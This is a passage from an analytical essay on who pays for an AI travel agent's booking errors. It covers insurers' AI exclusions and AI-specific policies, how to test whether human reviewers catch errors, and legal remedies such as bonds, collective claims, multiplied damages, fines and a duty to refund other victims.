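If the insurer cannot see whether an agency checks a sample, it charges everyone $60,000, and even an agency with $1 million stops checking. If it can see this, it charges agencies that check $12,000, and the $48,000 discount is enough to make both rich and poor insured agencies check. But the poor agency will not buy the policy voluntarily, because its total cost with the policy and the sample would be $33,900 a year, compared with $10,000 if it stays uninsured and does not check a sample.

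In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend compulsory cover for some uses of AI and premiums tied to safety standards, which they compare to the discounts car insurers commonly give for safe driving. They also warn that if only a few companies develop the leading models, a single model's failure could affect many businesses. An insurer that covers 500 agencies using the same model could face 500 claims at once, which makes AI errors harder to insure than ordinary clerical mistakes.

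Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so they matter little when an AI agent books the wrong hotel room. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions cover, which pays when a professional's mistake costs a client money. Such an exclusion gives a wealthy agency more reason to check the AI agent's work, because the agency must pay for errors itself. It gives much less added reason to an agency too poor to pay for them, and it leaves that agency's customers without compensation.

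Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering it in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses an AI system, and the policy covers losses if the system later performs below the expected level. An agency whose AI agent had always got 1% of bookings wrong would still bear the losses from those errors, but it might be covered if the rate rose to 5%. This works rather like a deductible, so the agency has a reason to keep checking for ordinary errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents and independent audits.

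Testing an AI agent shows an insurer how often the agent errs, but not how many of those errors a reviewer catches. If the insurer asks applicants only whether a person approves expensive bookings, an agency that allows its staff 24 seconds per booking can truthfully answer yes. The insurer would then reward nominal review, as a court does when it accepts a log of approvals.

Insurers have more reason than courts to look further, because they lose money if they are wrong. At the invented agency, a glance at every booking reduces expected losses from $3.00 to $2.85, while selective review reduces them to $1.56. An insurer that gave the same discount for both kinds of review would lose money on agencies that glance or overcharge those that review selectively. A competitor could test agencies' reviewers with planted errors and offer lower premiums to agencies whose reviewers catch more of them.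 Competition should therefore favour insurers that measure how well reviewers catch errors. This may take years, though, because insurers have little claims history for AI agents and a planted-error test costs more than a questionnaire.

### Remedies

Compulsory insurance suits the rare fault that spoils thousands of bookings. It would do little about small errors that nobody claims for, because the insurer would not pay for those either. It could make checking worse if insurers charged every agency the same premium, because an agency that checked less would pay no more. A legislator who requires insurance should therefore also let insurers inspect agencies' work and plant errors to test whether the agencies catch them.

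A bond makes a firm put up more of its own money. If the agency with $100,000 had to deposit another $200,000, it would have $300,000 at stake, enough to make the daily sample worth paying for. EU package-holiday organisers already need security against insolvency, but it covers prepaid money and the journey home, not compensation for a wrong room. It could be extended to booking errors, although a large deposit could keep small, careful agencies out of the market.

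Collective claims help when one fault harms many people in the same way. The EU's 2020 directive on representative actions requires member states to let approved bodies sue on behalf of groups of consumers. American companies often prevent group claims through arbitration clauses, which the Supreme Court upheld in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Even where group claims are allowed, fifty travellers who lost $300 each have only $15,000 between them, which would barely pay for a lawyer. Misread requests also differ from one traveller to the next, which makes the claims harder to combine.

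Courts could instead multiply damages. If one traveller in four claims, awarding her $1,200 for a $300 loss makes the agency pay $300 per error on average. But the larger award would attract more claims. If half the travellers claimed, each error would cost the agency $600 on average, twice the loss, and it would check too much.

Regulators can act without waiting for individual claims. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine businesses, and Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that American state attorneys general might investigate agents whose mistakes are frequent or severe enough. A regulator could examine a sample of bookings and base the fine on the errors it found, including those that travellers never noticed. Large fines, like damages, are still limited by what the firm can pay.

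For small recurring errors, a duty to search for other victims may work better than any of these. Suppose a traveller reports that the AI agent confused the two cities called Naples, and the agency's records show that the same fault affected fifty people. If one in four claims, the agency pays $3,750. If it has to find and refund all fifty, it pays $15,000, the full loss, and no one else has to make a claim. An agency might dismiss the original complaint as a one-off, so a regulator would need access to the booking records to check.
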